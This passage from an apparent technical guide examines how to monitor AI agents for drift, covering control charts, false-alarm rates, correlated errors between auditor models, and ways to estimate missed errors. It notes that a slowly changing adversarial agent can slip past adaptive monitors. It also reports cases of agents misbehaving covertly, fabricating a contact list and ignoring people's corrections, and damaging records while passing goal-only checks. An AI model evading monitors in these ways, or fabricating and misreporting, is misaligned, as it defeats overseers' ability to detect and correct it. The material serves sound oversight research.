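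In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) apply such charts to groups of agents. They ask every agent the same questions at each step, turn the answers into vectors, and measure the distances between agents and between steps. They use these distances to compute a single number for the group's behaviour at each step.

In one simulation, five agents running on GPT-4o-mini could learn from one another by asking questions. Of the 50 questions, 10 had answers that changed over time. A control chart with its reference period fixed at steps 100 to 300 raised repeated alarms as the agents learned, although nothing was wrong. An adaptive chart, whose reference period was always the latest 200 steps, mostly stayed within its limits.

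An adaptive chart eventually treats a lasting change as normal. If the average of the measurement shifts and stays there, then for only the next 200 steps is the chart more likely than usual to raise an alarm, because after that the reference period contains only shifted values. Methods that add up small deviations have the same weakness if they estimate their baseline from recent data. An adversarial agent can also avoid detection by an adaptive chart if it changes slowly enough.

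*Bistable by Construction* (2026) analyses moving averages in which old readings lose weight at a fixed rate per hour, and warns that these averages can fail when agents act faster or slower than expected when the rate was chosen. If a reading loses half its weight every hour, it still has 99% of its weight when the next one arrives a minute later, but only 11% when the next one arrives 3.2 hours later.

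These charts measure behaviour, which can be steady while beliefs are false. Helm and colleagues also ran agents that kept their first answer to each question. The group soon settled into a fixed pattern, so a chart of its behaviour would have shown almost no movement. But its accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, the level of chance.

When checking beliefs, an adaptive chart is useful for tracking totals, such as the number of mismatches the shop finds per sweep. A jump from two to eight might reveal a broken connection that no single alarm would explain. But with a reference period of 200 sweeps at 3.2-hour intervals, eight would count as normal after 27 days. The shop shouldn't use the chart to decide whether a particular claim is true, because a refund that has been missing for 200 sweeps is still an error. Comparing the claim with the database needs no estimate of what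 is normal, since the database is updated when something changes, such as a customer cancelling an order.

### A perfect score on an easy test

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a monitor for agents in financial firms that compares an agent's recent reasoning with reasoning from approved test runs. The software turns each text into a vector, averages the vectors in each set and computes a distance from the angle between the two averages. A distance above a threshold gives a soft flag, and a person reviews the agent. A distance of more than 1.5 times the threshold gives a hard flag, and the software takes the agent out of service. The software also takes the agent out of service if a soft flag stays unresolved past a time limit, which ranges from 2 to 14 days depending on the agent's risk tier.

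The monitor was tested on 17 simulated agents, using artificial vectors and no language model. Seven of the agents received an injected shift. The monitor gave all seven a hard flag and did not flag the other ten.

The test was easy because the shift was large. Distances were roughly 0.6 to 0.9 times the threshold for the undisturbed agents and 3.3 to 8.3 times for the shifted agents. No agent fell in between, where classification is hard. Ten undisturbed agents are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Even a monitor that flags 26% of undisturbed agents would have a 5% chance of flagging none of the ten.

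The thresholds were designed to flag 5%, 1% or 10% of undisturbed agents, depending on the tier. With three, three and four undisturbed agents in these tiers, the chance of no flags at all is

0.95³ × 0.99³ × 0.90⁴ ≈ 55%

The paper reports only one run, with one random seed. Even a monitor that worked exactly as designed would have had only a slightly better than even chance of raising no false alarms in that run.

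In the same simulation, a threshold meant to flag 5% of undisturbed agents in the highest tier flagged about 90%, because it was set using the wrong sample sizes. A common method splits the 500 approved runs into two halves and measures how far apart their averages usually are. In use, however, the monitor compares all 500 approved runs with only 100 recent ones. The variance of the difference between two averages is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the two halves and to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 in use, so the threshold was too low. Narayanan and Nagaraj corrected this by drawing samples of the same sizes as in use. They caution that their method may still set the threshold too low for real agents, whose behaviour can change slowly or vary more than it did in the test runs.

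In tests of robot monitors, *RESCUE* (2026) found that one monitor, set to a false-alarm rate of 5% on validation data, had a rate of 26.5% in the evaluation. If the shop's rate rose by the same factor, from 2% to 10.6%, each sweep would raise 21 false alarms and precision would fall to 8%. Another monitor in the study had a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, but by the study's estimate, acting on its alarms cost more than it saved.

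Planting false entries to test an auditor has the same limitation as the simulated shift. Finding a planted refund of 4,000 euros that never happened indicates good recall on obvious errors, but false alarms come from true claims, such as those involving split payments or late updates. To measure false alarms, someone has to check every alarm from ordinary sweeps for a while. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks of true claims without a false alarm. Fifteen sweeps would be enough if the checks were independent, but it takes longer in practice because the same claims return in each sweep.

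### The people who receive the alarms

Low precision matters partly because people stop responding to alarms. Meta's engineers wanted no false positives in their measurements because they thought people would quickly learn to ignore an unreliable alarm. Axelsson found no experiments on this in intrusion detection and turned to studies of power stations, paper mills and ships. Axelsson interpreted these studies to mean that most operators would lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms were false.

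Srikumar and Nguyen report that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. The figure doesn't show that false alarms cause the burnout, and it doesn't come from people who supervise agents. Srikumar and Nguyen also point out that reviewing an agent's decision often takes knowledge of the field, so the shop can't always hand its alarms to whoever is free.

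Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends converting every false-positive rate into an expected number of cases for people to review. At a rate of 1%, a million harmless actions would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Jarmak also cites an experiment in which having people review only selected cases detected about 15% more misbehaviour, at a false-positive rate of 1%, than spreading their attention over everything. The agents in the experiment misbehaved covertly, so the gain may differ for honest errors.

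An alarm also needs to be answerable. "Mismatch on order 4403" leaves the owner to repeat the whole investigation. Jarmak's own agents may interrupt her only with a message that contains the outcome at stake, a question she can answer in one line, the options, a recommendation and the reason the software cannot decide. She adds that every escalation needs a named person with the power to decide, the supporting evidence, a statement of what is on hold and an event that ends the hold. For order 4403, supposing that the customer's card had expired, the message could look like this:

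| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Who decides | The owner |
| Question | May the shop refund 25 euros by bank transfer instead of to the card? |
| At stake | The customer is waiting for money that never went out |
| Evidence | The entry "refund issued" of 10:20; no refund in the ledger at 11:00 or 11:30; the provider's notice that the card has expired |
| Options | Ask the customer for bank details; offer store credit; wait until tomorrow |
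| Recommendation | Ask for bank details |
| Why the software cannot decide | The owner approved only a card refund |
| On hold | Refunds for order 4403; all other work continues |
| What ends the hold | The owner's answer, if the ledger still shows no refund just before payment |

The condition in the last row guards against an outdated approval. If somebody refunds the customer by hand before the owner answers, the software must discard the approval and report the change. The format is a practitioner's design, and Jarmak has not measured whether such messages save attention or prevent errors.

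The shop can also use the owner's answers to adjust the sweep. If the owner marks each alarm as real, false or harmless, the shop can calculate precision for each type of claim and find the searches that need repair. The answers don't cover what the sweep missed, so Jarmak recommends that people also review a sample of cases that raised no alarm, including the kinds of cases where the monitor is likely to fail.

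## Blind spots that agents and auditors share

A shared blind spot is an error that a checker misses for the same reason the agent made it. Both may rely on the same faulty evidence, misjudge good evidence in the same way, or lack any record of the relevant fact. Unlike a false alarm, missed drift leaves no sign for anyone to investigate. Adding a second checker reduces misses only where its errors differ from the first checker's.

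### Three sources of shared error

Suppose a nightly program copies the warehouse's stock counts into a file, but it stopped working on Friday. On Monday the file still lists 30 blue vases, although the last one sold on Saturday. The orders agent reads the file and accepts an order for two vases. The auditor checks the agent's belief against the same file and reports a match. Both read the file correctly, so a better model would make the same mistake. The auditor needs different evidence, such as the warehouse's live count.

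For order 4408, the shop offered the customer a grey lamp instead of a black one. The customer replied by email that the grey one would do if it arrived by Friday, but it can't arrive before Monday. The orders agent records that the customer accepted the substitute, and an auditor running on the same model also overlooks the condition. The evidence is complete, so fetching the email again wouldn't help, but a different model or a person might notice the condition.

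The orders agent believes that the parcel for order 4427 contains two lamps, but the packer put in only one. Nobody at the warehouse weighs or photographs parcels, so no auditor can find the error in the shop's records. To make such errors detectable, the shop has to create a record, for example by weighing every parcel. Until then, the auditor should report the claim as "unknown".

| What both share | Case | Remedy that fits | Remedy that fails |
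|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The stock file from Friday | Read the live count | A different model reads the same file |
| Judgement | The condition in the customer's email | A different model or a person reads the email | The same model reads the email again |
| Missing instrument | The contents of the parcel | Weigh parcels and store the result | Any auditor that reads only existing records |

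When an auditor misses drift, the owner can find out what to fix by rerunning the auditor with the correct evidence. If it now finds the drift, it lacked evidence the first time. If it misses the drift again, its judgement is at fault. If no record contains the evidence, the system needs new instrumentation to collect it.

Failures of judgement seem to be common. In the study that describes the Alex Turner case, Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. A second reader of the same transcript could have caught many of these errors. The other 27 transcripts contained no contradicting evidence, so an auditor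 would have had to look outside them. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how far human annotators would agree with these labels.

Even when an instrument exists, it can cover too little. In one task from *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), agents damaged records 20 times. In 18 of those cases, they left the status field alone and changed something else, such as a description or a plan. The built-in checker tested whether the agent had reached its goal, so it scored all 18 as successes, and only a comparison of the whole state exposed the damage.

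### The arithmetic of two checkers

Let p be the probability that a checker misses a drift. If two checkers miss drifts independently, the probability that both miss one is p². In general, it is

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A yes-or-no event with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). Multiplying that by ρ gives the covariance, which is the amount by which joint misses exceed p².

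Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of drifts. If their misses are independent, 4% of drifts get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%. Out of 100 drifts, the first checker misses 20, and the second finds 16 of those if the misses are independent, 8 if the correlation is 0.5, and none if it is 1.

The same formula applies to a single auditor that sweeps twice. For example, if the auditor always misses one drift in nine and has a 10% chance of missing each of the others on each sweep, its misses on the two sweeps have a correlation of 0.5. The table compares this auditor with one whose misses are all due to chance.

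| Sweeps | Drifts still missed if every miss is due to chance | Drifts still missed with the fixed blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 11.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 11.1% |

More frequent sweeps therefore find drifts missed by chance sooner, but they still miss the drifts in the blind spot. In the shop, a new drift appears every 50 hours and costs $5 per hour. If each drift that the sweeps can't find lasts a week before a customer's complaint reveals it, these drifts cost the shop an average of (1/9) × 0.02 × 5 × 168 ≈ $1.87 per hour, however often it sweeps. At the best interval, the sweeps and the drifts they find cost only about $0.33 per hour.

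*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyzes the general case, in which an answer must pass a chain of checks. The errors that survive the first checks are mostly those the checker tends to miss, so each further check removes a smaller share of them. In one example, half the answers are initially wrong, each check accepts 30% of wrong answers, and the checks' verdicts have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 0.24% if the checks were independent.

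Han's analysis also shows that extra checks can do harm. If checks sometimes reject correct answers, a long chain of them may remove more correct answers than wrong ones. The theory treats the checks as interchangeable, and Han tested it only on synthetic data.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Long before language models existed, engineers assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority's output. The method depends on the versions failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

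Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and every program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had been through several million tests.

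Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

The shared failures involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results at limited precision. More than one forgot that the angle formed by three points on a line can be either 180 degrees or zero. Knight and Leveson traced neither mistake to the specification. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people who work separately make mistakes in the same places.

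The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently. Supporters of the method disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Hatton later showed that using several versions can improve reliability even when they don't fail independently.

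In the shop, this suggests that a second auditor built by a different company can still miss the same difficult claims. For example, the email about the grey lamp is hard for any reader in a hurry.

### How alike language models err

Language models have more in common than the students did, since their training data overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard.

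| Question set | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after accounting for those factors. One pair from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two models. Their measure includes only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both are wrong and can't serve as ρ in the formula for two checkers.

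Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score that allows for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach, so a score of 0 means no more similarity than chance, and 1 means identical answers. Nine models, given no answer key, then judged the free-text answers of 39 models. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of the higher marks are deserved, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65.

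For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was right 51% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%. An auditor related to the billing agent might be similarly lenient toward it.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. A pair of better auditors can still leave fewer errors undetected, although the second auditor adds less. If two auditors each miss 20% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, 8.8% of errors get past both. If better models halve the miss rate to 10% and the correlation doubles to 0.6, 6.4% get past both.

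The highest correlations come from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. They hardly changed when Spiro left out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

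Part of the correlation arises because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 0 or 1. A surprising event therefore pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misreading. An auditor who looks up a refund in a ledger faces much less uncertainty about the outcome, so 0.8 is probably too high for the shop.

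### Tests closer to a drift audit

None of these three studies measures drift audits. Their models answered questions or made forecasts but had no system state to read. Some newer work is closer to a drift audit.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), models reviewed 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30 pieces, according to the study's logs. In the main comparison, a fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 found by both. Together they found 85 (56.7%), while two Claude reviews combined found 64 (42.7%).

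The two reviewers missed the same 65 errors. If their misses were independent, they would have shared about 54, so the correlation is about 0.31. The mixed pair's benefit may also come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, since two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well. Song chose one of the original model's better runs for the comparison, and a program matched findings to planted errors without a human check.

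*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports more favourable results. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% in research tasks and 20.6% in programming. This low overlap doesn't show that the models err independently. If overlap is the proportion of all errors that the two models share, two independent models that are each wrong in 20% of cases would overlap by only about 11%.

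*EAIR* (2026), a study of risks in companies' multi-agent systems, comes closest to a measured drift audit. It tested auditor agents built on models from several developers on the same 100 records of agent runs, some of which contained a planted risk. The only planted cases Kimi K2.6 missed were three of the ten involving information-state drift. Four of the other five auditor set-ups found all ten, so the misses were not common to all of them. However, each set-up ran only once, and every auditor also reported findings in some runs labelled negative. Because the auditors all read the same records, the test can't show what happens when the record itself is wrong.

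### When a group's common reference moves

Agents that work together can drift away from the actual state of the system even when no single error caused it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, calls this shared-understanding drift. The agents keep adapting to one another's vocabulary, conventions and files, which can gradually move away from the facts or from what the owner asked for, even though each agent reasons validly from the information it has. In a cascade, by contrast, one agent's error spreads to others, and a false consensus forms at a decision point such as a vote.

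In the shop, "refund issued" at first means that the provider has paid. On a busy day, the billing agent starts writing it as soon as the provider accepts a request, since payment nearly always follows. The coordinator notices that some refunds arrive later and starts telling customers to wait three days. The orders agent starts closing orders marked "issued". After a month, all three agents use "issued" to mean "requested", and their entries are consistent. If the auditor learns what "issued" means from the status file, it will find no mismatch when the provider later rejects a refund marked that way.

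To prevent this, the owner can store the definition of "issued" where no agent can edit it. An entry counts as issued only if the ledger contains a completed payment of that amount. The sweep then tests every entry against this definition, even if the agents have come to use the word differently. Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of regular check against an outside reference. They also suggest marking which shared files an agent generated and which somebody has verified.

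One example comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent, running on Claude Sonnet, to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, spending more than eight hours each, while people repeatedly told them that it didn't exist.

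The episode isn't a pure case because it began with one fabrication, and Reid and colleagues describe it as a cascade that turned into lasting drift. It still shows that using models from different companies doesn't prevent a shared false belief if the models all rely on the same file. Counting the contacts in the file would have revealed that there were none, but an auditor that checked only whether the file existed would have reported a match.

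### Weighing the remedies

Finding a different source of evidence should usually come before finding a more skilled auditor, because even a perfect auditor can't correct a wrong record by reading it. In *DeepFact* (2026), agents checked factual claims and then audited one another's verdicts. Weaker agents auditing stronger ones did about as well as the reverse, which suggests that the available evidence limited them more than their skill did. But a second source helps only if it doesn't derive from the first. If an agent reads in Friday's stock file that there are 30 vases, a dashboard that takes its numbers from the same file will also show 30.

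An auditor from a different model family helps when the evidence is sound but could be misread. *Gym-Anything* (2026) compared two audits of the set-up of a program for investigators, one by the model that built it and one by another model. Both found the main fault, that some tasks relied on data nobody had loaded. Only the second model found that a file was in the documents folder while the task description placed it on the desktop.

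*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, suggests how much using models from different families might help. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. At those correlations, two auditors that each miss 20% of problems would both miss 12.5% of them if they came from the same family and 9.4% if they came from different families.

Adding auditors soon stops helping because their errors are correlated. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. The 21 judges in the labelling study, with an average correlation of 0.36, were equivalent to about 2.6. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes for nine judges on three sets of language questions. The best single judge roughly matched or beat the whole panel on those sets.

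The second model also has to be capable enough. In Song's experiment, the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than a fresh session of the original model. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) describes a screening of seven low-cost models for a chain of agents in which each agent could escalate a problem. Three of the seven escalated nothing in 300 calls. Two such auditors would always agree and never find anything. A different model can also add its own false alarms. By Song's keyword-based count, about 9% of the false alarms from other companies' models came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, as when a reviewer flags a real tool as non-existent.

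Checks written in plain code don't misread emails, but they cover only what their author thought of, and any omission is repeated at every sweep. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a program that checks agents' commands before they run. The program caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. Its checks of syntax and of whether the named program exists raised no false alarms but caught only half of the errors. All the false alarms came from its check of the commands' options, which relied on help texts that were sometimes incomplete.

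If a model related to the shop's agents writes the checking code, the code may contain the same misconception, such as counting "accepted" as "paid". A person should therefore read the conditions the code tests.

Human spot checks are expensive, but a person can check things that no record covers. If 2% of the shop's parcels have the wrong contents and the owner opens ten a week, the owner will find at least one error in about 18% of weeks. That is too slow to protect customers, but after a few months the errors found would be enough to justify buying scales.

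The owner shouldn't rely on the auditor to choose which claims a person needs to check. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested whether models can tell which criteria a verifier is able to check. Every model overstated what the verifier could check, and the models tended to make the same mistakes on the criteria that mattered most. The evidence on overstatement comes from only 24 criteria for one lending agent, so the direction of the error is more reliable than its size.

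### Measuring what the auditors miss

The most direct way to measure the auditor's recall is to plant known mismatches and count how many it finds. If it finds 16 of 20, its estimated recall is 80%, although with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. The planted cases should cover each source of shared error. The owner could stop updating the stock file for a test product, use a test customer's account to send an email that includes a condition, and ask the warehouse to leave an item out of a parcel addressed to a friend.

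Invented errors may be easier to find than the agents' own. Han cites a study of 14 open models by Tsui (2025), in which models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves but caught the same errors when they came from outside. The shop should therefore keep a copy of the records behind every drift it discovers late and use them to test the auditor. It can also estimate ρ by running the auditor twice on each case, since Han shows that two verdicts per error are enough.

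Without planted cases, the shop can estimate the total from the overlap between two auditors. Suppose that in the same sweep one finds 12 real drifts and the other finds 10, with 8 in common. The first auditor found 8 of the second one's 10, so its recall is about 80%. If its 12 drifts are 80% of the total, there are

12 × 10 / 8 = 15

drifts in all. The two auditors found 14 different ones between them, so about one remains. Somebody has to confirm every reported drift first, because false alarms would distort the count.

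The estimate assumes that the auditors miss drifts independently. If both tend to find the easy ones, their overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. If five more drifts are hidden behind the old stock file, where neither auditor can see them, the formula still gives 15 when the true number is 20. The estimate is too high when the auditors specialise in different kinds of claim, because they find few of the same drifts.

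Song's experiment shows how far off the estimate can be, because the true number of errors is known. The two reviewers found 56 and 64 errors, with 35 in common, which gives an estimated total of 102, but the actual total was 150. An operator relying on the formula would have expected about 17 errors to remain after the two reviews, but 65 remained.

Checking a random sample of claims by hand avoids much of this bias, because the owner doesn't choose claims by how easy they are to check. If the owner finds five false claims and the auditor had reported three of them, the auditor's recall is about 60%. But when only 2% of claims are false, finding five takes about 250 checks, and the owner can still miss errors that leave no record.
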